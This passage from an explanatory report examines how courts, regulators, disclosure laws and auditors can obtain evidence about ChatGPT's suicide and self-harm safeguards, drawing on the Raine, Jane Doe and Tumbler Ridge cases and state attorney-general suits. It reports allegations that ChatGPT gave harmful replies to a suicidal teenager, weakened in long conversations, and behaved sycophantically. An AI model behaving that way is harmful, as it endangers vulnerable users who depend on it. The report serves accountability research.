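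In discovery, each side sends the other written questions and requests for records. The answers and records go to the opposing lawyers and usually stay out of the public court file. A protective order limits who may see confidential material and normally bars the lawyers from using it outside the case. The public mostly hears about discovery when the two sides disagree over it and a judge has to rule.

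Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. A sworn answer is stronger evidence than a press statement, but the witness may not know much. When a company itself has to testify, it chooses who speaks for it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI litigation, quotes a March 2026 order in a copyright case in which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that a pattern of objections had obstructed the questioning. Lawyers asking how a suicide classifier works would therefore want records of the classifier as well as a witness's description.

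Each side then hires experts to analyse the evidence. Their reports may be partly redacted, and each expert works for one side, but they can work from the same records and criticise each other's methods. A failure rate that both sides' experts accept would be more reliable than almost any other evidence discussed so far.

Internal documents become public if a party files them and the judge refuses to seal them, or if lawyers show them at trial. At trial, the public can also hear witnesses answer hostile questions. But a jury can decide whether the company is liable to a particular plaintiff without estimating how often a safeguard fails.

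### Which records to ask for

Suppose the mother in the opening example sues because no alert came. OpenAI's log shows that the classifier gave her daughter's message a score of 0.72, below the alert threshold of 0.80. The change history shows that someone had raised the threshold from 0.70 two weeks earlier because, according to an email, the reviewers could not keep up. That change is the most important fact in the case, and with the score alone, the failure would have looked like an ordinary miss.

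| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Classifier scores, with the time and the threshold then in force | Whether the system detected the danger and what it should have done next |
| Routing logs | Which model and system prompt produced each reply |
| Change histories | When the company altered a model, prompt or threshold, and who approved it |
| Launch reviews | Which weaknesses staff knew about before release |
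| Internal test results, including unpublished ones | Whether the company had already seen the same failure |
| Reviewers' notes and alert records | Whether a person saw the case, what they decided and how long it took |

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will seek internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and communications about the product, which would help show what the company knew. To find out why one girl's mother received no notification, the mother's lawyers would also need the logs from the girl's account for the evening in question.

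The records also have to still exist when someone asks for them. A user's phone may keep the chat but won't have the classifier scores. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang recorded in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that OpenAI's deletion of some ChatGPT output logs had been an issue in the case since January. The law firm Duane Morris describes the court's approach as "preserve broadly first, negotiate smartly later". In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), it advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A family considering a lawsuit should immediately ask the company to pause deletion of the user's records.

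### Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages

The Raine family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They say 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. According to the lawyers, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him. If these allegations are true, the classifier repeatedly detected the danger, and the failure was in how OpenAI's systems responded to the flags.

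It is unclear where the scores come from. Adam's parents found the chats on his devices after he died, which gave them the words and pictures but no classifier scores. The lawyers present the figures as what "OpenAI's own systems recorded", without explaining how they got them. The lawyers also refer to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score text and images, so they could have run Adam's chats through it after his death.

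The 377 flags would show that OpenAI's system had detected the danger while Adam was alive if OpenAI recorded the underlying scores at the time. Scores from a later run would show only that OpenAI had a tool capable of detecting it. In either case, the flags would not show that an employee saw the warnings.

The lawyers' figures are also hard to reconcile. They say Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, and that 17% contained self-harm language. At that rate, one week would produce about 357 such chats, almost as many as the system allegedly flagged in seven months. The classifier may have missed most of them, or the lawyers may have used a much broader definition of self-harm language than the classifier did. A list of every message with its score and time would settle this.

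More than half of the 377 flagged messages (196) scored 50% or lower, and a company that acted on every score that low would raise many false alarms. But 23 scores above 90% on one account are much stronger evidence than a single one, so it is fair to ask what OpenAI's system was supposed to do as they accumulated.

The lawyers also allege that the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. This would be a different failure from not acting on flags, because the classifier missed the danger and produced no flag to act on.

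| Question | The family's copy of the chats | What discovery would add |
|---|---|---|
| What did ChatGPT write to Adam? | The replies themselves | OpenAI's complete copy, to check for anything missing |
| How often did suicide come up? | The lawyers count 213 mentions by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT | Little, if both sides have the same chats |
| Did the classifier flag him at the time? | No direct evidence | The original scores and thresholds |
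| Did anyone at OpenAI see the flags? | No direct evidence | Review queues, notes and staff testimony |
| Did OpenAI know GPT-4o was weak in long chats? | Examples of bad replies | Test results and launch reviews from before May 2024 |

On the last question, the family's lawyers rely on a result that OpenAI published four months after Adam's death. They say that in the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before launching it. The result is a reason to ask how OpenAI tested the model, but the company may have run tests with several turns and not published them. The newer test may also have been harder for other reasons. Dated test results would show what OpenAI knew at launch.

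OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That could be true even if the system flagged 377 messages. Experts could compare the dates of the referrals and the flags. If ChatGPT referred him to help often in the autumn but rarely in April, that would support the family's claim that the safeguards weakened. If the referrals continued at the same rate until he died, OpenAI's defence would look stronger, although the company would still have to explain the harmful replies. The public can't make this comparison yet because the full transcripts are under seal.

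### Twelve California cases before one judge

The Raine case is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve suits from several California courts, including Allan Brooks's (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the suits, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it.

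Coordinating the lawsuits reduces repeated work in gathering evidence, because the plaintiffs are suing the same company over the same product. OpenAI can produce a launch review once, and a witness need not give the same deposition twelve times. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected terabytes of data and many depositions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) calls their summary of the cases "a partisan presentation", but the summary still indicates what discovery might reveal. Of the eight cases it describes, five concern deaths and only two involve minors. Discovery may therefore reveal more about ChatGPT's general safeguards than about its protections for teenagers.

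The drawback is delay. Judge Murphy paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over and barred new discovery motions in the meantime, though the parties still had to try in good faith to resolve existing disputes. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), more than 11 months after Adam's parents sued. Neither order settles which internal records OpenAI must produce. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that the lawyers behind four new suits expected those suits to join the existing cases.

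Some evidence may emerge sooner in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, ruling that the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

### An account that OpenAI closed and reopened

A woman suing as Jane Doe got a court order for chat logs much faster. Her case concerns threats to another person, but it involves the same steps as a safeguard against self-harm. A system flags a user, and someone has to decide what to do.

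According to Doe's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI told her ex-boyfriend on 28 August 2025 that it was closing his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI refused the same day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day it restored his access, which it said it had "incorrectly deactivated". Doe's lawyers can quote these emails because he had been secretly copying her on his messages to OpenAI.

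If the emails are genuine, they show that OpenAI's safeguard triggered and that the company then reversed the result, but not who reversed it. Doe's lawyers allege that a human member of the safety team did, but the email is signed only "The OpenAI team". A reviewer may have looked at the man's chats, or OpenAI may have found a fault in the classifier and restored a batch of accounts automatically.

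Investigators need to know whether the company lacked a safeguard or someone overrode one, because the remedies differ. If no system had flagged the man, OpenAI would need better detection. If an employee dismissed a correct warning, a more accurate classifier would not have helped, and the company might need clearer criteria, more reviewers or a second opinion before restoring an account. A test of the classifier could even count an overridden warning as a success, and the same could happen with a parental alert.

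Restoring the account was not necessarily a mistake about weapons, either. The man might have posed no risk of mass casualties but still have been dangerous to Doe. If someone reviewed the account, their notes could show whether OpenAI considered only the category that the system had flagged.

The complaint is less reliable on what a reviewer could have seen. The lawyers say in the opening pages that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the employee reviewed it. Later, they explain that the title comes from a screenshot the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI had restored his account, and they cite it as evidence that he had been getting worse since. The conversation may not have existed when OpenAI decided to restore the account. The lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that Doe had no direct access to the man's chat logs.

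Doe reported the man to OpenAI in November 2025. Her lawyers say that OpenAI replied, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling", and that she then heard nothing more. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the November reply, unless "the situation" meant something new, such as the man's release from custody. OpenAI's record of how it handled her report would show what it knew.

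Doe sued on 9 April. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked for faster discovery as well as protection. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued. Doe could say she was in immediate danger, but a family suing after a death usually has to wait for ordinary discovery. The logs also wouldn't include a reviewer's reasons, which would be in a different record.

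### Samples of millions of conversations

Lawyers need a sample of many users' conversations to estimate how often a safeguard fails. The best precedent for getting one is the copyright litigation that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

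OpenAI had proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Getting the whole sample would also be crucial in a case about safeguards, because experts who saw only the conversations that a company's classifier had flagged could count its false alarms but could not identify the people it missed.

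The court also had to protect users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), it relied on the sample being a small part of what OpenAI held, on OpenAI removing identifying details, and on a protective order restricting access. OpenAI said it "strongly disagrees" that the logs were relevant, and appealed while preparing to comply.

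Experts could use a sample of this size to measure even rare failures. OpenAI drew it at random from December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the rate was the same in the earlier period, and each log contained only one message, the sample would include about 10,000 such messages. If experts found that ChatGPT had answered 1% of them badly, the margin of error would be only about 0.2 percentage points.

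However, the sample would be a poor way to study what happens to one person over several months. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the total were 20 billion, the sample would contain one log in a thousand, so a user with 500 conversations would probably not appear. Nobody could use it to check whether a warning in March affected a reply in April. To check that, a court would have to sample accounts and order OpenAI to produce all the chats from each one. Those chats would be much harder to anonymise, because months of conversation can identify someone even without a name.

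In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and news articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). This is the closest precedent for testing a mental-health safeguard before and after a change. For example, a court could order samples from the months before and after 3 October 2025, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model. Clinicians could then grade the replies without knowing their dates to check OpenAI's claim of a 65% reduction in bad responses.

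The Raine family can't simply use the copyright plaintiffs' logs. The protective order restricts them, and the 20-million-log sample ends five months before Adam died and almost a year before OpenAI's October update. Even with names removed, a judge might also be more reluctant to release conversations about suicide than a random mix of conversations about recipes, homework and news.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

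On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, families and the province are suing OpenAI in a federal court in California. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. The judge noted that she had told ChatGPT she was a minor struggling with her mental health, which makes her conversations relevant to anyone checking mental-health safeguards.

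OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, ruling that the company had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access. She called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate when many of the conversations had already appeared in the press. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how she dealt with OpenAI's arguments:

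| OpenAI's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for sealing |
| British Columbia's privacy law applies | OpenAI's reference was vague, and the province itself opposed sealing |
| The US Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosure | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

The judge allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, and set the release for 8 December. She held back conversations about weapons and explosives and gave the two sides 14 days to discuss a proposal to seal less of them. That exception seems right, but it means the public will find it easier to check how ChatGPT responded to the user's distress than how it responded to her questions about weapons.

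On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

Those totals are selective too, because OpenAI's summary omits how many times ChatGPT should have refused but didn't. Its 1,800 refusals would mean 50 failures if there were 1,850 dangerous requests, but 1,800 failures if there were 3,600. OpenAI might also prefer to avoid the question of why 1,800 refusals in one person's chats did not lead to stronger action. Its legal answer is that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". The full logs should let readers check both sides' quotations against the surrounding conversations, but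 not against the classifier scores or any discussion among OpenAI's staff.

### Settlements, privacy and delay

A company can end a lawsuit by settling, and most civil cases never reach trial. A settlement may get the family money and changes to the product years sooner, and grieving parents shouldn't be expected to refuse one for the sake of research. But a protective order normally continues after a settlement, and lawyers may have to return or destroy the confidential records. The public could be left with only the family's unproved allegations and the company's denial. Families can try to negotiate to have specific records published, such as test results or the number of flags on the account.

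Releasing chats can raise privacy problems even when the user has died. A dead teenager can't consent to the release of his chats, and his parents may want some of them public and others sealed. The chats may also name friends, teachers or relatives who don't know they are in a court file. Judge Corley noted that in more than a month, no individual or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, but people who don't know they appear in the logs can't object. Removing their names before release would protect them without hiding how the chatbot behaved.

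Even the other side's lawyers may be unable to get some chats. In June 2026 a New York state judge blocked a demand for a person's ChatGPT records because the records were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). That exception would seldom cover a suicidal teenager's conversations, but it could matter for an adult like Brooks if he had also asked a chatbot for help with his case.

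Lawsuits can take so long that the evidence they produce describes models the company has already replaced. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and won the order for 20 million logs almost two years later. By then OpenAI had replaced the models that wrote many of the conversations. Discovery in the Raine case will similarly cover GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. It can establish responsibility for what happened in 2025 and show how OpenAI makes decisions about safety, but it can't show whether ChatGPT's current alerts reach parents.

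Evidence from one lawsuit can help in another once it is public. The Raine family's lawyers cite a hearing transcript from the copyright litigation to support their claim that OpenAI can make ChatGPT stop a dangerous conversation. The copyright plaintiffs won access to portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, after Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman revealed its existence. If a judge unseals a launch review or a set of classifier scores in one of the twelve California cases, lawyers elsewhere will know what to request.

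## What regulators and attorneys general can compel

A state attorney general, the chief lawyer for a US state, can sue a company for misleading the public about its safeguards even if no injured user has come forward. The attorney general can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Between June and November 2026, ten states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had called ChatGPT safe when it was not.

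### When a safety promise is deceptive

Consumer-protection laws ban deceptive claims in business. In Florida, according to a court decision that the Attorney General cites, a claim is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. The company need not have intended to deceive, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the equivalent federal law, uses a similar test and presumes that claims about health and safety matter to consumers.

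The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a rule it set out in a 1984 policy statement. If OpenAI tells parents that an alert will reach them within an hour, it should already have evidence that alerts usually do. An outside tester has to find alerts that failed, but a regulator can ask what evidence OpenAI had when it made the promise, and may win if there was little or none. The rule is less useful against vague claims, because courts generally treat statements like "we care about families" as sales talk that needs no proof.

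If the mother in the opening example sued over an injury to her daughter, she would have to show that the missing alert caused it, and OpenAI could argue that she might not have seen an alert in time. A state suing over the same alert would have to show what OpenAI had told parents and how the feature really worked, but it could win even if the girl was unharmed. Florida has made both kinds of claim, along with a fraud claim that falls between them.

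| Florida's claim | What the state has to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | OpenAI's words or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The dated statement, and tests or records that contradict it |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knew or should have known that the statement was false, and consumers relied on it | Internal test results, and testimony from users and parents |
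| Negligence, defective design or failure to warn | OpenAI's conduct caused injuries | Full chats, medical records and expert witnesses |

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each deceptive act if OpenAI knew or should have known that the act was deceptive. Internal test results therefore matter even in a case about advertising, because they can be evidence of what OpenAI knew.

Some of OpenAI's defences against injury claims wouldn't work against a deceptive-practices claim. In three suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's deceptive-practices law covers services as well as goods, so the state doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT is a product. The state also contends that people who use ChatGPT for free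 pay for it with their data.

The main weakness of deception law is that a company can comply by promising less. OpenAI already promises parental alerts only "in limited high-risk situations". Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, a claim that doesn't depend on a promise. To prove unfairness, the state has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the product's benefits, so it again faces much of the difficulty of proving harm.

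### The suits by Florida, eight other states and Oregon

Florida sued first, on 1 June, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The case soon moved to federal court, and in July the state was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September, more than three months after Florida sued, settling which court would hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

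Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. Such a request goes far beyond correcting a misleading advertisement, but it can bring evidence out early because each side has to give the judge reasons to grant or refuse it long before a trial.

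On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations reaching the same conclusion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

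The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Those limits have little to do with users in distress.

Iowa's lawyers cite suits in which parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their children's deaths (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Those allegations are still unproved, and repeating them in a second court does not strengthen them. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark suggests that he knew about the risks, but he made it in public, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid them.

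Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit against OpenAI seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no particular incident in the state had led to the suit (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). According to Nair's *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (2026), his office based the figure on how many Oregon children use or could use ChatGPT, so it is not an estimate of how many were hurt.

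Oregon's evidence about the new teen mode comes mainly from the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. In OPB's summary, the state said this version did not alert parents about topics such as suicide and eating disorders. That is too broad, because the Institute's testers received two alerts after the launch. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) describes the result more accurately, separating the new accounts from those with weeks of sensitive conversations.

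OpenAI responded to the tests by saying that alerts can take a few hours to start. It also said a technical issue may have delayed them, according to Nair, who cites the news site Engadget. If so, the testers not waiting long enough can't fully explain the results, and real families may have missed alerts too. Nair also reports that the Institute gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that governs the company. That would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the testers as hostile.

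Oregon also objects that teenagers can use ChatGPT without linking a parent's account. This seems weak as a deception claim, since OpenAI's own help page says parents can "optionally link accounts". The allegation about consent is stronger. OpenAI's rules require a parent's permission for users under 18, but the state says that until August 2026 a teenager could sign up with just an email address or phone number, without OpenAI verifying that permission. Anyone could have tested the sign-up process in a few minutes at the time, and a dated screen recording would now be good evidence.

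In the state's announcement, Rayfield said that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Outside tests can't establish what OpenAI's staff knew, so Oregon will need internal records. Their knowledge matters because Oregon is asking for separate penalties for each wilful violation.

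The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to make its parental controls and notifications work as advertised. An order in those words would leave the two sides arguing about what OpenAI had advertised. A requirement that, say, 95% of warranted alerts reach a parent within an hour would be much easier to enforce.

### Three statements in Florida's complaint

Florida's lawyers say they have personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief". That suits a deception case, because what the company said is the easy part to prove. The complaint's footnotes cite news stories, studies, OpenAI's web pages and other lawsuits, but no internal records obtained by subpoena. Someone who already follows the subject would learn little new from it about how the safeguards work.

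| What OpenAI told the public, according to Florida | Florida's evidence that this was misleading |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | No age verification, alerts only for parents who link accounts, tests with simulated teenagers, and Adam Raine's death |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | A safety research team reportedly received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power after a promise of 20%, and its former head said safety came third |
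| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI allegedly cut GPT-4o's testing from months to a week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time |

The first statement is the best one to challenge. "By default" suggests that a teenager is protected without anyone changing a setting, but a parent has to link accounts to receive any alerts. The two tests are less convincing because they date from August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Florida's lawyers found the statement online on 1 June 2026. In one test, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. That figure combines ChatGPT with other chatbots, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT answered.

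Florida's lawyers also write that the free version has no age verification "whatsoever". They don't mention age prediction, which OpenAI had announced in 2025. Their statement may be literally true, because age prediction estimates a user's age without verifying it, but a judge deciding what protection teenagers got by default would want to know about both.

"Core to our mission" is much harder to disprove, because it has no agreed measure. The evidence is also about a team working on the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. It may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT handles a suicidal user well. The 20% promise would have been better to challenge, because OpenAI's computing records could confirm or disprove it.

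Florida doesn't quote OpenAI saying its testing was adequate, so the company could reply that it never said so. The evidence about GPT-4o is more specific. One employee said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". But the team that said its work was squeezed was evaluating catastrophic risks, and may not have been responsible for tests on suicide or delusions. The test schedule and the self-harm results would show whether OpenAI rushed those tests too.

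OpenAI has publicly answered the states only in general terms. When the eight states sued in October, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep building safeguards with experts. This answer addresses the charge about teenagers but not those about computing power or testing. "Industry-leading" is also a new safety claim, and a regulator could reasonably ask which products OpenAI compared and how.

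### Demands for information before a lawsuit

An investigator can order a company to answer questions or produce records without first filing a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. The company's answers usually stay confidential, even if the regulator's questions are made public.

| Demand | What the regulator asked about | What the public can see | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
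| FTC study orders, September 2025 | How seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, test for harm, limit it and inform parents | The questions | Each company's answers, apart from what the FTC puts in a report |
| FTC subpoenas, 2026 | Safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies at Anthropic and OpenAI | The FTC's confirmation and press reports | The documents and testimony |
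| Subpoena from 42 US states, June 2026 | OpenAI's advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health data, and treatment of minors and older people | Press summaries | OpenAI's answers, unless a state uses them in court |
| Australian eSafety notices, October 2025 | How four companion-chatbot companies protect children from sexual content and from material on suicide and self-harm | The announcement and any summary eSafety publishes | Details that eSafety leaves out |
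| Ofcom information notices in the UK | Whatever Ofcom needs to check that a regulated service follows the law | Ofcom's published decisions | Most business information |

The FTC's 2025 orders are the most relevant here because the agency asked companies how they measure harm before and after launching a chatbot. But the FTC issued the orders for a study, not to enforce the law against a particular company, and such studies can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, its chatbot findings would appear in mid-2029, long after companies had replaced the models covered by the study.

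The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are part of an investigation into possible violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Executives could explain in testimony why their company changed a threshold or launched a model despite a bad test result. If an investigation ends without a lawsuit, however, the public might never see that evidence.

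New York's attorney general served the 42-state subpoena on 12 June, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena also covers sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is relevant to cases like Allan Brooks's. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). If one of these states sues, its complaint may be the first to quote OpenAI's internal records on these subjects.

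Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has done more than most regulators to publish what companies tell it. In its reports on earlier notices about child sexual abuse material, it compared the companies' answers by name. In 2023 it fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for failing to answer some questions properly. But its chatbot notices went to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, so the answers won't help anyone check claims about ChatGPT or Claude.

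Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can use the Online Safety Act 2023 to require a company to run a test or demonstrate a feature while Ofcom officials watch remotely. For ChatGPT's parental alerts, officials could choose the test message and follow it through the classifier, human review and delivery to the parent. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other, so Ofcom would first have to establish that the law covers the feature.

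### Laws that require companies to disclose safeguards

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose some information even when they aren't under investigation. Companion chatbots are systems that can meet a user's social needs with human-like conversation. Since 1 January 2026, their operators have had to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They also have to publish details of the protocol on their websites, so outsiders can check in a few minutes whether a company has done so.

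Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and its protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful chatbot replies to them. The office will publish data from the reports, but the law does not require it to verify the reports.

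The number of referrals will be a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. If a company reports two million referrals one year and three million the next, it may have improved its detection, gained users or started showing hotlines to people who don't need them. The needless ADHD referrals in the Institute's tests, for example, would count the same as referrals for suicidal teenagers. To calculate a failure rate, the state would also need to know how many users should have received a referral and didn't.

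SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts but does not specify which, so two companies could count differently and both comply. It is also debatable whether a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is a companion chatbot for every user. A company that thinks its chatbot isn't one might file no report.

The reports could still be useful as evidence. Once a company has described its protocol to the state, investigators can compare that dated statement with its logs, and a false statement could support a deception claim. Anyone injured by a violation can also sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, but companies don't have to file annual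 figures, so outsiders have less to check.

### Monitoring after a settlement

Bernard and Hendrix say the suits against OpenAI echo many of the claims in the states' case against Meta over children's safety, which was settled in August 2026. Reports of the settlement's value differ widely. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, gives $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the states' approach won $942 million from Meta. The two figures may cover different things. Neither would show parents whether a safeguard works. For that, someone independent must be able to inspect the safeguard after the company has paid.

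Under its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor reports to the FTC, so the regulator gets regular evidence without starting a new investigation, but the public does not automatically get the full findings.

A settlement could require OpenAI to publish the figures it has so far left out about ChatGPT's parental alerts, such as how many it sends. It could also let the states choose the test accounts and repeat the tests without warning, which would give OpenAI less opportunity to prepare. A state that found a failure could go back to the same court to enforce the agreement, without having to prove that a new advertisement was deceptive.

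## Giving auditors access to the evidence

If a settlement let the states inspect ChatGPT's safeguards, they would still need an auditor, meaning an outsider who checks a company's claims against records that customers can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that such audits barely existed at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators worked through the same interface as any developer, under confidential contracts they had each negotiated with the company. They mostly tested models and seldom examined the safeguards around them.

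### What an auditor would ask for

| To check | The auditor needs | And uses it to |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The live settings for each type of account, with every change and its date | Confirm that the safeguard was on for these users that day |
| Operation | Classifier scores and thresholds | Separate dangers the system missed from those it detected and ignored |
| Operation | The company's test conversations, grader and individual ratings | Rerun a sample and have clinicians regrade it |
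| Operation | Records of alerts and human reviews | Time each step and reread the cases that reviewers rejected |
| Operation | A sample of real conversations | Estimate how often the safeguard fails |
| Effect | Company experiments, and what users did afterwards | Compare similar users with and without the safeguard |

Auditors can learn little about which safeguards a user had from the model's name, because a company can keep the same model but change its system prompt, filters, routing, memory or thresholds. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". An auditor who tests a copy of the product has to confirm that it matches the live version, and keep checking that it still does.

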